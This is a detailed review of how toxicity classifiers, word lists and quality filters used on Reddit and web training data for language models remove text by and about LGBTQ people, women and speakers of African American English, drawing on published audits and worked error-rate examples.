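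They do say that subtler bias, and toxicity without openly offensive terms, remain in the data they kept. Filtering by source is meant to catch that kind of text, but it works only for communities on the list. Habib and colleagues studied 118 hateful subreddits that Reddit had neither banned nor quarantined, which contained 141 million comments from January 2015 to October 2018. The 38 banned or quarantined subreddits in the study contained 27 million. Those totals include harmless comments, and the study did not cover every ban, but they suggest that developers who rely on Reddit's decisions could miss more text from hateful communities than they remove.

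Members of banned communities also post elsewhere. Thomas and colleagues found that most bans led only about 4% to 10% of affected active users to leave Reddit. The rest could carry on in subreddits that aren't on any blocklist. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because earlier research they cite found that users who stayed on Reddit after the r/fatpeoplehate ban used less hate speech than before.

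A developer can avoid all these decisions by not using Reddit. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, did this for the public part of the training data for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. They accept that sources like Reddit contain a lot of information about the world, but worry that without thorough filtering these sources may also contain many "discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions". They chose mostly curated and moderated sources instead, hoping to reduce harmful bias. Copyright would probably have ruled out Reddit anyway, because they wanted only text that was in the public domain, permissively licensed, or shared with its owners' agreement.

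Leaving out Reddit removes both its abuse and its support communities, so the choice of replacement text matters. Some of GPT-NL's Dutch text comes from archival works that are all at least 100 years old. These must contain plenty of outdated opinions, and none can describe what it is like to be gay or Muslim in the Netherlands today.

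## Scoring text with toxicity classifiers

A developer can filter Reddit data with a toxicity classifier, which scores the text itself from 0 to 1, instead of relying on lists of words or communities. The score depends on all the words together, so a classifier can catch "People like you shouldn't be allowed near children," which contains no slur. Ideally, it also gives a low score to a comment in which someone proudly calls herself the loudest dyke at the march. How often it scores both kinds of comment correctly depends largely on the comments used to train it and the people who labelled them.

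### From labelled comments to a score

Many classifiers are trained on a set of comments that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, released in 2017. People had tagged some of the comments as toxic, severely toxic, threatening, insulting, obscene or hateful towards an identity. Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers so that its scores match these tags as closely as possible.

Ai2 trained two classifiers on the Jigsaw comments to filter Dolma. It trained the "hate" detector to flag comments with any of the Jigsaw tags, except those tagged only as obscene, which it labeled acceptable. It trained the "NSFW" detector to flag comments tagged as obscene. Either detector can remove a sentence, so a compliment like "that was fucking gorgeous, sis" may pass the hate detector and still be removed by the NSFW detector.

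Both detectors use fastText, a small program that is quick enough to run on an entire corpus. A simplified version of such a classifier adds up a weight for each word and turns the total into a score:

z = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here b reflects how common toxic comments are in the training set, and each w reflects how strongly a word indicates toxicity. FastText works similarly but averages the words' contributions instead of adding them.

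Ai2 ran the detectors on each sentence and deleted only those that scored above the threshold. This keeps more text than deleting whole documents, but it can leave odd gaps. If a post reads "A man on the bus called me a dyke. I got off and cried," the filter might keep only "I got off and cried."

### Choosing the threshold

Ai2 compared two thresholds on web text. The filters removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text at a threshold of 0.4, and 29.1% to 34.9% at 0.0004. Taken literally, a score of 0.0004 means that a sentence has a 1 in 2,500 chance of being toxic. Lowering the threshold removed roughly another quarter of the text, all of which the classifiers had rated as more likely harmless than toxic.

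Most scores fell close to 0 or 1, so choosing 0.2 or 0.8 as the threshold makes little difference. Thresholds near zero remove much more text. Small test models generally did better after training on the more heavily filtered text, but Ai2 chose 0.4 because a stricter threshold would have left it short of data. It planned to use stricter thresholds in future versions. Benchmark results and the amount of remaining text don't show whose writing the filter removed.

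For Apertus, an open Swiss language model from 2025, developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of web documents with the highest scores in each language, rather than every document above a fixed score. When training the classifiers, they counted an example as toxic if annotators had given it any score above zero for violence and abuse, or for bias about race, gender and sexuality, religion or disability.

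Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language removes the same share however much abuse there is. If only 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four out of five deleted documents are harmless, even with a perfect classifier. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents stay. The rule does prevent one language from losing a larger share than another because its classifier gives higher scores overall. It doesn't do the same for groups that share a language, so most of the 5% removed from English could in principle come from a few communities.

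### Why identity words and dialect raise the score

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, cite two studies that help explain why classifiers overrate the toxicity of identity mentions and AAE.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon and colleagues, 2018) deals with identity words, which appear often in abusive training examples, so a classifier learns to use them as signs of abuse. Suppose that one in ten comments in a training set is toxic, but half of those containing "lesbian" are, because people often use the word as an insult. In the simplified classifier above, b would be about −2.2, which gives a comment with no telling words a score of 0.1, and the weight for "lesbian" would be about +2.2. The total for "My sister is a lesbian" is then zero, which gives it a score of 0.5, and a filter with a threshold of 0.4 deletes it.

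A toxicity classifier can learn to treat mentions of lesbians as a sign of abuse even when every training comment is labeled correctly, because its training set contains too few ordinary sentences about lesbians to balance the abusive ones.

Labels on comments in African American English (AAE) can be wrong. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators rate AAE as more offensive. If they mark a joke between friends as rude because of its dialect, a classifier that reproduces their judgements perfectly will repeat the mistake. The usual accuracy test won't reveal the mistake, because developers normally test a classifier on comments that the same annotators labelled. Adding more AAE comments could strengthen the association between AAE and offensiveness if annotators labelled them in the same way. Developers who retrain or recalibrate a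 classifier therefore have to address the labels as well as the mix of examples.

### Measuring errors for each group

The false positive rate for a group is the share of its harmless text that the classifier flags:

false positive rate = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts from or about the group

Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 harmless comments, 500 of them in African American English (AAE). If it flags 50 of the AAE comments and 190 of the other 9,500, its false positive rate is 10% for AAE and 2% for the rest. The overall rate is only 2.4%, which obscures the fact that AAE comments are five times as likely to be flagged. Even so, filtering lowers AAE's share of the comments only from 5% to about 4.6%.

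Ai2 checked its toxicity classifier for dialect bias on unfiltered Reddit comments. It used subreddits devoted to particular countries, each with more than 50,000 comments. It assumed that most commenters lived in the country their subreddit covered, and that the true rate of toxicity was about the same in every country. The share of comments flagged differed by less than 5% between any two countries, at every threshold. Ai2 concluded that the classifier had little or no dialect bias.

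This is useful evidence about national varieties of English, but it doesn't settle the question for minority groups within a country. A subreddit about the United States mixes AAE with other American dialects, and the test did not compare harmless comments about gay people with harmless comments on other topics. A difference of a few percentage points could also matter a lot if the classifier flags only 5% or 10% of comments.

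### How accurate the scores are on Reddit

Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, tested Perspective on Reddit comments because they needed a reliable way to find abusive accounts. They used a public dataset of 16,000 comments in which five people had rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "very toxic." They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic."

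They reported precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and F1, which combines precision with recall. Recall is the share of all toxic comments that the classifier catches. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. At a threshold of 0.9, Perspective's general toxicity score had a precision of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.24, which implies a recall of about 0.16. A filter with that threshold would delete 49 comments that the raters did not consider toxic for every 51 they did, and would still leave about 84% of the toxic comments in the corpus.

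Perspective also scores severe toxicity separately. At the same threshold, this score had much higher precision, at 0.75, but its F1 of 0.02 implies that it caught only about 1% of the toxic comments. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but usually flags more harmless text too.

The classifier's precision on Reddit is probably even lower than 0.51. As Kumar and colleagues note, the dataset was designed to include fewer non-toxic comments than a random sample would, so the classifier had fewer chances to flag one wrongly. For example, if 20% of the sample but only 5% of Reddit were toxic, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.18 on Reddit.

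The researchers therefore labelled further comments themselves and found that precision depended heavily on who had written them. Among comments with a severe toxicity score above 0.8, 72% were toxic if the account had ever posted a comment scoring above 0.9, compared with 29% for other accounts. A filter that scores each comment on its own therefore makes a disproportionate share of its mistakes on people with no record of abuse.

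Kumar and colleagues also found many high Perspective scores in communities tagged as 18+, where people post nude pictures of themselves and often invite sexual replies. They excluded these communities, which contained 79 million comments, because the scores were a poor indicator of harassment there. Their results show that Perspective made many errors on Reddit, but do not compare minority groups with anyone else.

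### Tests on queer slang and reclaimed slurs

In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on queer slang. Their dataset has 3,405 sentences containing more than 500 slang terms. Most of the sentences come from Reddit, and the rest from podcasts and from film and television subtitles. Annotators judged every sentence harmless, so any sentence a classifier flags counts as a false positive.

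At a threshold of 0.5, Dolma's hate detector flagged 7.81% of the sentences, or about 266. HateBERT, a language model trained to recognise hate expressed without slurs, flagged 31.16%, or about 1,061.

Dolma's figure is more informative for training data because Ai2 used that classifier to filter Reddit. Ai2 set the threshold at 0.4, but most scores lie near 0 or 1, so the result would probably be similar. Dolma's NSFW detector, which was not tested, may well have removed more. Veloso and colleagues did not run the classifier on a matching set of harmless sentences without queer slang, so the 7.81% does not show how much more often it flags queer slang than ordinary conversation.

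A HateBERT classifier that looks for hidden hostility can catch abuse that a word list misses, but in this test it also flagged nearly a third of harmless sentences. A developer who used it to filter training data could therefore remove a lot of harmless text. Meta used a similar model to measure toxicity in Llama 2's training data, apparently without deleting anything.

Reclaimed slurs received the highest toxicity scores, but some sentences with "throw shade," meaning to insult someone subtly, or "drag family," a group of drag performers who support one another, scored just as high. Many such terms come from African American and Latino drag communities, so a filter may misclassify them because of their connection to both race and sexuality.

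Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) studied reclaimed slurs in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They collected tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and turned 109 of the tweets into templates by removing the slur. They then filled the templates with eight different slurs to create a dataset called QueerReclaimLex. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each sentence would be harmful if a member of the targeted group had written it, and whether it would be harmful if an outsider had.

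The annotators judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful if a member of the group had written them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider had. A classifier that receives only the sentence has to give it the same score in both cases. Assuming that outsiders wrote all the sentences, Perspective and another toxicity classifier, Detoxify, had a precision of about 0.8. Assuming that members of the group wrote them, none of the systems tested, including three language models, had a precision above 0.4.

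In 464 sentences, the wording itself made the writer's identity clear, for example by using "us" for the group. These should have been the easiest to get right, but Perspective's precision on them was 0.08, and that of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, was 0.05. Precision was this low partly because so few of the sentences were harmful. The published recall figures fit a total of 15 harmful sentences, which would mean that Perspective flagged about 18% of the harmless ones and GPT-3.5 around 60%. Detoxify would have flagged about half, but the test was biased against it because the researchers had chosen the original tweets for their high Detoxify toxicity scores.

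Dorn and colleagues also found that the choice of slur affected the scores of language models given only basic instructions much more than it affected human judgements. It explained at least 19% of the variation in the models' scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

### When community members disagree

All these tests depend on someone deciding which sentences are harmless. Developers could ask members of the group concerned, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) examined how well that works. The study used 300 posts from Twitter and existing hate speech datasets, not from Reddit, with 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, "bitch" and a slur for gay men. Six to nine people from the relevant community labelled the posts for each slur.

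The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was no higher than 0.33 on any question. Researchers usually want about 0.8. One question asked whether the writer, if a member of the group, was reclaiming the slur at all. Alpha for that question was 0.21 for "bitch," 0.10 for the slur for gay men and slightly below zero for the n-word.

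The annotators in Dorn and colleagues' study agreed much more than those for *IYKYK*, giving the same answer for 83% of sentences when they assumed that a member of the group was writing. However, they had a detailed definition of harm, and the researchers had removed 88 cases in which two annotators gave opposite answers. The *IYKYK* annotators received definitions of reclaimed use but no training, and had to make finer distinctions. Agreement seems to depend a lot on the question and the instructions, so reporting a false positive rate for reclaimed slurs with decimal places overstates its precision.

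Disagreement between people does not explain all of a classifier's errors. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between the two was 0.14 when annotators assumed the writer was not Black and 0.42 when they assumed the writer was Black. Perspective gave none of these posts a score below 0.40. Its scores were much closer to the judgements about writers assumed not to be Black, so they would be a poor guide for filtering conversations among Black users.

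The difference for "bitch" was small and in the other direction, with a gap of 0.18 for members of the group and 0.22 for outsiders. The gaps were nearly equal for the slur for gay men, though Perspective made some errors unrelated to reclaiming. It gave a high score to one post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the slur is also British slang for a cigarette.

### Can newer language models read the context?

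Perspective API will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The obvious replacements are language models, which can follow written instructions and take the whole sentence into account. In principle, they should be able to distinguish a slur used as an insult from a reclaimed one.

Chance and Chang compared four general language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with four moderation systems on the 300 posts from *IYKYK*. The task was to decide whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and the researchers took the community annotators' majority view as the correct answer. For systems that report only whether a text is harmful, they counted a harmful verdict as "derogatory."

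No system did well. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. The majority judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, a moderation model from Ai2, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

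Adding definitions helped some models and hurt others. The F1 of Google's ShieldGemma for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a sentence to its policy allowing reclaimed language. But ShieldGemma also gave derogatory posts lower toxicity scores, so a filter using it would let more abuse through. Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. The models' explanations tended to repeat the wording of the definitions, whichever answer they gave.

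Chance and Chang found the weakest results for the n-word and see this as a particular failure to understand Black communities. That may be right, but disagreement among the annotators could also explain it. Community members agreed most about "bitch," less about the slur for gay men, and no better than chance about the n-word. The models' agreement with the majority generally followed the same order. When annotators agree no better than chance, their majority vote is close to random, and even an excellent model would have trouble predicting it. WildGuard's result is harder to explain this way, because it flagged every reclaimed post, and no plausible set of labels would justify that.

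The age of the models is another reason for caution. GPT-4o and most of the others date from 2024, and the open ones had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Current models are far more capable and may do much better. A related task provides a little evidence. Veloso and colleagues asked GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and more recent OpenAI model, whether a slang term had its queer meaning in a given sentence. Its F1 of 0.78 is quite good, but recognising that "mother" is a compliment is different from judging whether a slur is harmful.

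Even a better classifier couldn't reliably label many of the sentences in QueerReclaimLex from the text alone, because the right label depends on the writer's identity. When Dorn and colleagues stated in the prompt that the writer belonged to the targeted group and included four worked examples with explanations, precision on sentences by group members rose from 0.18 to 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.19 to 0.40 for Llama 2. A developer filtering Reddit usually doesn't know the writer's identity, and inferring it for millions of accounts would invade users' privacy. Chance and colleagues oppose such predictions because they would support surveillance.

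Reddit data also includes context that these tests left out, such as the subreddit's name, the parent comment and the account's earlier posts. Kurrek and colleagues changed many labels after rereading comments in context, so it can greatly affect human judgements. A current language model might also benefit from this context, although running one on hundreds of millions of comments would take far more computing power than running fastText. Dolma's filters score each sentence by itself, even when the parent comment would show that it is a joke.

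## Which groups lose most: audits that compare filters

Dolma's hate detector flagged about 8% of harmless sentences with queer slang, but that number alone doesn't show whether a word list would have done better. Comparing them requires running both on the same text and counting whose words each one removes. Four audits have compared several filters this way, all on general web text rather than Reddit comments, so they are a better guide to corpora built from Reddit links than to Reddit's own discussions.

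Three of the four audits also cover quality filters, which keep text that resembles a chosen reference set, such as Wikipedia. Developers use them mainly to remove spam and badly written pages. Quality filters can delete far more text than toxicity filters do, and some use a reference set that comes from Reddit.

### Men and women named on web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. They used software to find people's names in the text, then looked up each person's gender and origin in a list of 10.8 million people drawn from Wikidata, a public database run alongside Wikipedia. Their "post-colonial" group roughly covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

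An average sample had about 128,000 mentions of people, 79% of them men. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
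| Dolma's hate detector | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, an open-source classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

C4's word list removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men. Dolma's hate detector removed much less overall, but it removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men. Perspective removed too few mentions to compare the groups, since its 0.11% rate for post-colonial women amounts to about six mentions in the sample.

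Pornography explains part of the gap. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women in flagged sentences, but it was not among their five most common before filtering. The men in flagged sentences had much the same occupations as men in general. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but the table doesn't distinguish an advertisement for a sex video from a newspaper interview with an actress.

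Some of the men's losses look like mistakes. The most common match from C4's list was "dick", and every sentence in the test contained somebody's name, so the list probably removed sentences about people like the actor Dick Van Dyke. If so, the gap between women and men in sexual text is wider than the table shows. The researchers deleted only the matching sentence, whereas Google deleted the whole page, so the real C4 filter must have removed more mentions of every group.

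The quality filters, by contrast, removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. At the table's rates, C4's word list would lower that share to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%, even though it deletes a third of the mentions of women. A developer who checked only shares would see an improvement for women and miss those deletions.

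The OpenWebText filter was not good at removing abuse. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged, so the flagged share of the corpus rose by about a quarter. The Wikipedia filter had a similar but smaller effect.

The toxicity classifiers also differed in what they flagged for removal. Dolma's hate detector flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's detector did. Two developers who both report having "removed toxic text" may therefore have removed mostly different sentences.

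The main limit of this design is that it covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata. It has no category for sexuality or for being transgender, and it would miss a post in which a woman writes about her mother without naming her.

### How a quality filter passes on Reddit users' preferences

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The method has four steps:

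1. Collect text assumed to be good. The researchers took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books and OpenWebText.
2. Collect the same amount of text, 240 million words, from random web pages.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two collections apart by their words and pairs of words.
4. Score new web pages by how much they resemble the good collection, and favour those with high scores.

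At step 1, Reddit users' votes decided which pages went into OpenWebText. The classifier at step 4 applies those preferences to the rest of the web, so it can exclude a blog that doesn't resemble what Reddit users upvote, even if its author has never heard of Reddit.

Only a third of the examples of good text in the rebuilt GPT-3 filter came from Reddit links, but the share can be larger. The filter for the Pile, an open corpus from EleutherAI, took all of its good examples from OpenWebText. Another well-known classifier, made for the DCLM corpus, learned partly from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive, so Reddit users' own writing serves as a model of good text.

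Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 survey figures showing that 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. These users linked mostly to professional journalism. In OpenWebText, 1% of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the BBC and The Guardian are the two largest sources. The classifier therefore reflects both the interests of young men and the house style of large newspapers.

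To find out whose writing the filter scores highest, the researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

Two of their examples show this preference. A cheerful interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, while a report on Colin Kaepernick, the American football player who knelt during the national anthem to protest police brutality and racial inequality, scored 0.99. Text about a minority group can evidently score very high if it reads like news. A teenager's first-person post about coming out would probably score much lower than a newspaper article about teenagers coming out.

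The researchers then matched 968 of the schools to census data. Other things being equal, a school in an entirely rural county would score about 7 points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Schools in areas with more graduates and more expensive homes scored higher. These effects are modest, and all the school and neighbourhood measures together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

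When the researchers added each school's racial make-up to the analysis, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect on scores, although a larger share of Asian students was associated with higher scores. This is a weak test of how the filter treats African American English (AAE), because teachers and student editors probably remove most of it before an article appears.

The scores also had little to do with quality in the usual sense. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as high as those from reliable ones. For essays from an English exam, the exam question predicted the score far better than the examiner's mark did.

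### Which authors the filters drop

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used what people write about themselves on their websites. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, of which 2.6 million belonged to individuals, and took one other page at random from each site. One program picked out the author's roles from sentences such as "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother", and another worked out the country. They then ran ten quality filters and language detectors on the random pages. None of the ten was a toxicity filter.

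For most of the filters, the researchers looked at the top-scoring and bottom-scoring tenths of pages. If a filter's scores were unrelated to who wrote a page, about 10% of any group's pages would fall into each. With the OpenWebText filter, 43% of game developers' pages and 34% of software engineers' pages were in the top tenth. The bottom tenth included 31% of home inspectors' pages and 25% of estate agents'. This is roughly what one would expect from a filter that reflects Reddit users' tastes.

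The groups that lost most changed with the filter's reference set. The Wikipedia filter put 20% of pages by people who call themselves "momma" in its bottom tenth, and about the same share of pages by dental assistants and wedding planners. A filter modelled on pages that Wikipedia cites put 25% of quilters' pages in its bottom tenth. Most of the quality filters also slightly favoured more prestigious occupations.

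Some of these losses matter less than they seem to. Many low-scoring pages in the sample were lists of products, such as estate agents' lists of flats, and a model probably gains little from more of these. The researchers had expected filters to prefer the polished writing of organisations, but nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often.

The language detectors had the clearest regional bias. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and in others the detector failed to recognise English that was full of foreign names. Dolma's Reddit pipeline also starts with a language detector, so it may remove a bilingual user's comment that switches to Spanish halfway through. Nobody seems to have measured this on Reddit.

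Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because people less often state them on such pages, and guessing would lead to errors. Their study therefore didn't directly measure how filters affect LGBTQ or Black authors. They cite a 2024 study by Hong and others, which found that a filter for captioned images excluded data from LGBTQ people at higher rates.

### How much African American English survives, and what kind

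In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect model as Dodge and colleagues to search 12 training corpora for AAE, which they call African American Language. The model classified 0.03% of OpenWebText's documents as AAE, compared with 0.07% of C4's and 0.12% of Dolma's. FineWeb-Edu, which its developers filtered strictly for educational value, had the lowest share at 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

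Filtering with C4's word list also changed which features of AAE were most common in the remaining text. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but was much rarer afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may therefore affect some AAE speakers more than others, depending on region and class.

They also ran 16 filters on web pages that the dialect model had confidently assigned to AAE or White-aligned English. These included language detectors, quality filters and Dolma's toxicity classifier. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAE pages worse scores on average. Dolma's classifier was among them, even though Ai2's comparison of national subreddits had found little or no dialect bias.

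Thirteen of the 16 filters gave AAE a lower average score, but that doesn't measure how many pages they deleted. If the difference in averages is small and most pages clear the threshold, a filter may remove very little.

A more serious problem is that much of the text labeled AAE is not AAE. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 texts that the dialect model had picked from C4. They found features of AAE in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of AAE between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those with a probability of 0.9 or more. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

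The filter comparison used only pages that a model had given at least a 0.8 probability of being in African American English (AAE). If these pages resemble the ones from C4, some filters may have been giving low scores to spam about Lil Wayne rather than to AAE. The same problem affects the 42% removal rate for AAE reported by Dodge and colleagues, who used the same model to identify the dialect.

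Another test avoids this difficulty by using text from known sources. Of the 16 filters, 11 gave higher scores to transcripts of AAE speakers in conversation than to either hip-hop lyrics or tweets. Everyday speech therefore does comparatively well, but few such transcripts are online. This suggests where developers look for text matters at least as much as how they filter it.

The AAE that remains in C4 is often a poor sample of how people talk. About 12% of these documents shared a run of at least eight tokens with a collection of hip-hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this an underestimate because lyrics appear online with varied spellings. However, eight tokens is only about six words, so some matches could be common phrases.

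The annotators thought 51% of the texts in which they found AAE were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a person. The others included social media posts by companies imitating AAE, such as one that told customers to "ball out" by clicking a link.

The annotators also judged 24.5% of the surviving texts to reinforce stereotypes and 28.9% to be inappropriate for a model to write. The stereotype figure is very unreliable because the annotators agreed no better than chance. They agreed much more about who sounded like a native speaker. C4 had higher rates of both stereotypes and inappropriate text before the word list was applied, so the list removed some bad material along with the ordinary AAE.

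### Transgender people, women and the question of the denominator

The most recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looks at identity mentions in Common Crawl sentences and compares four filters: C4's word list, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

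These percentages are so high because the researchers calculated them among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The word list flagged about three quarters of the sentences about transgender people in that set, which doesn't mean it would delete three quarters of everything written about them.

That kind of percentage can even make a filter look harsher on the group it flags less often. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 1,000 about cisgender people. The filters together flag 50 of the sentences about transgender people, and the word list flags 38 of those, or 76%. They flag 100 of the sentences about cisgender people, and the word list flags 49 of those, or 49%. The list would look much harsher on transgender people, although it had flagged 3.8% of all sentences about them and 4.9% of those about cisgender people. Only flag rates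 for unselected text could rule this out.

The published figures for cisgender mentions are also odd, because the four filters' rates add up to only 77%. If at least one filter had flagged each sentence, the rates would add up to at least 100%. The group must therefore include some sentences that no filter flagged, and it is unclear what total the percentages are based on.

The other filters show no comparable bias against transgender mentions. Hatebase flagged them less often than cisgender ones (3.5% versus 5.7%) because its slurs mostly target other groups. Dolma's classifier also flagged transgender mentions slightly less often, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing in either group.

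The most striking result is for Central America. C4's word list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention the region's countries or people, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. The paper reports only that each region had at least 50 sentences, but Central America probably had 400 or more, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them. A tiny sample therefore doesn't explain the result, but the sentences could still come from a few websites that repeat the same advertisement. Until someone checks how many sites they came from, this result is not good evidence about how filters affect text about Central Americans.

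The finding that people would keep 88.5% of the text that filters flagged also needs some caution. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and agreed on 85% of their answers. The researchers chose extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Those are likely to be borderline cases, so the figure for all flagged text could well be lower.

The students could also choose to keep a sentence they considered harmful, because they weighed the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They wanted to keep a film review that mentions a "blonde baby dyke" and a drag queen, which is easy to agree with. One of them also wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, which many developers would delete without hesitation, because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

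### Developers disclose less about their filters

Outsiders can run audits like these only if they know what the filters are. Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and training data, and concluded that developers now share less. Early models such as BERT used sources like Wikipedia and books, with no filter for harmful text. Later, some developers published both their filters and the results, as with C4. Most of the recent reports described the filters only in general terms. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers for harmful or low-quality content but doesn't give enough detail to reproduce them.

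The reports for ten of the models they list, including Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and Amazon's Nova, don't mention filtering out harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier think developers lost interest in filtering training data and turned to fixing models after pretraining. They may be right, but a company can also filter heavily without reporting it. The newest reports in the survey date from 2024.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the amount of text left after each stage of filtering. Its English web text, excluding technical subjects, fell from 47.0 trillion tokens after deduplication to 14.9 trillion after a set of rules and 6.7 trillion after a quality classifier. The company trained that classifier on a language model's judgements of several hundred thousand documents, so the standard came from written instructions to the model and not directly from Reddit votes. The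 company also tested the classifier on well-written documents about taboo subjects, which matters for sex education and much LGBTQ writing.

Reflection AI also found that a standard set of rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of its selected web text on mathematics, code and science, so it separated out that text first and filtered it on its own. A developer could likewise measure how much discussion by and about minority groups a filter would delete.

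### Where the audits agree and conflict

The audits agree most about C4's word list. In both studies that compared the two, it removed text about women more often than text about men, and African American English became rarer after filtering, as Dodge and colleagues had found. However, the two studies of women are not fully independent, because Stranisci worked on both and both used pages from the same month of Common Crawl.

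The audits' results conflict on Dolma's hate detector. In the test on named people, it removed Western women three times as often as Western men. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, it flagged sentences mentioning women only slightly more often than those mentioning men (25.5% against 23.5%). That paper used only sentences that some filter had flagged, which could explain the conflict. If Dolma's detector and the other filters all flag women more often, Dolma's share of the flagged sentences may be about the same for both sexes. The rates for named people better indicate what a developer would lose, because that test started from text that no toxicity filter had selected.

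The OpenWebText quality filter kept more mentions of named women than of named men, yet *AboutMe* found that the same filter was unusually likely to give low scores to sites about women's fashion. These results are compatible because famous women appear in news stories, which the filter scores highly, while a clothes shop's page may consist of sizes and product names.

The evidence on race is harder to reconcile. Most of the filters in *Data Caricatures* scored AAE lower, but the GPT-3 filter showed no significant penalty for schools with more Black students. Both results could be true if the filters respond to dialect rather than the writer's race, since a Black student's standard news report would contain no AAE for them to penalize. But some of the supposed AAE was spam, so the penalty for real AAE could be smaller than it looks. Rerunning the 16 filters on pages that native speakers had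 confirmed as AAE, and on pages of similar length and subject in other dialects, would do much to settle the question.

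## What filtering does to the trained model

Removing 42% of the pages in African American English (AAE) might not make a model worse at AAE, because the remaining pages could be enough to learn from. To find out, researchers have to train one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, then compare them. This is expensive, so they more often adjust a finished model to write less toxic text, which they call detoxification. Detoxification can go wrong for similar reasons, but it removes nothing from the corpus, so its results may not reliably predict what a data filter would do.

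### Loss and perplexity

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts a piece of text. At each step the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

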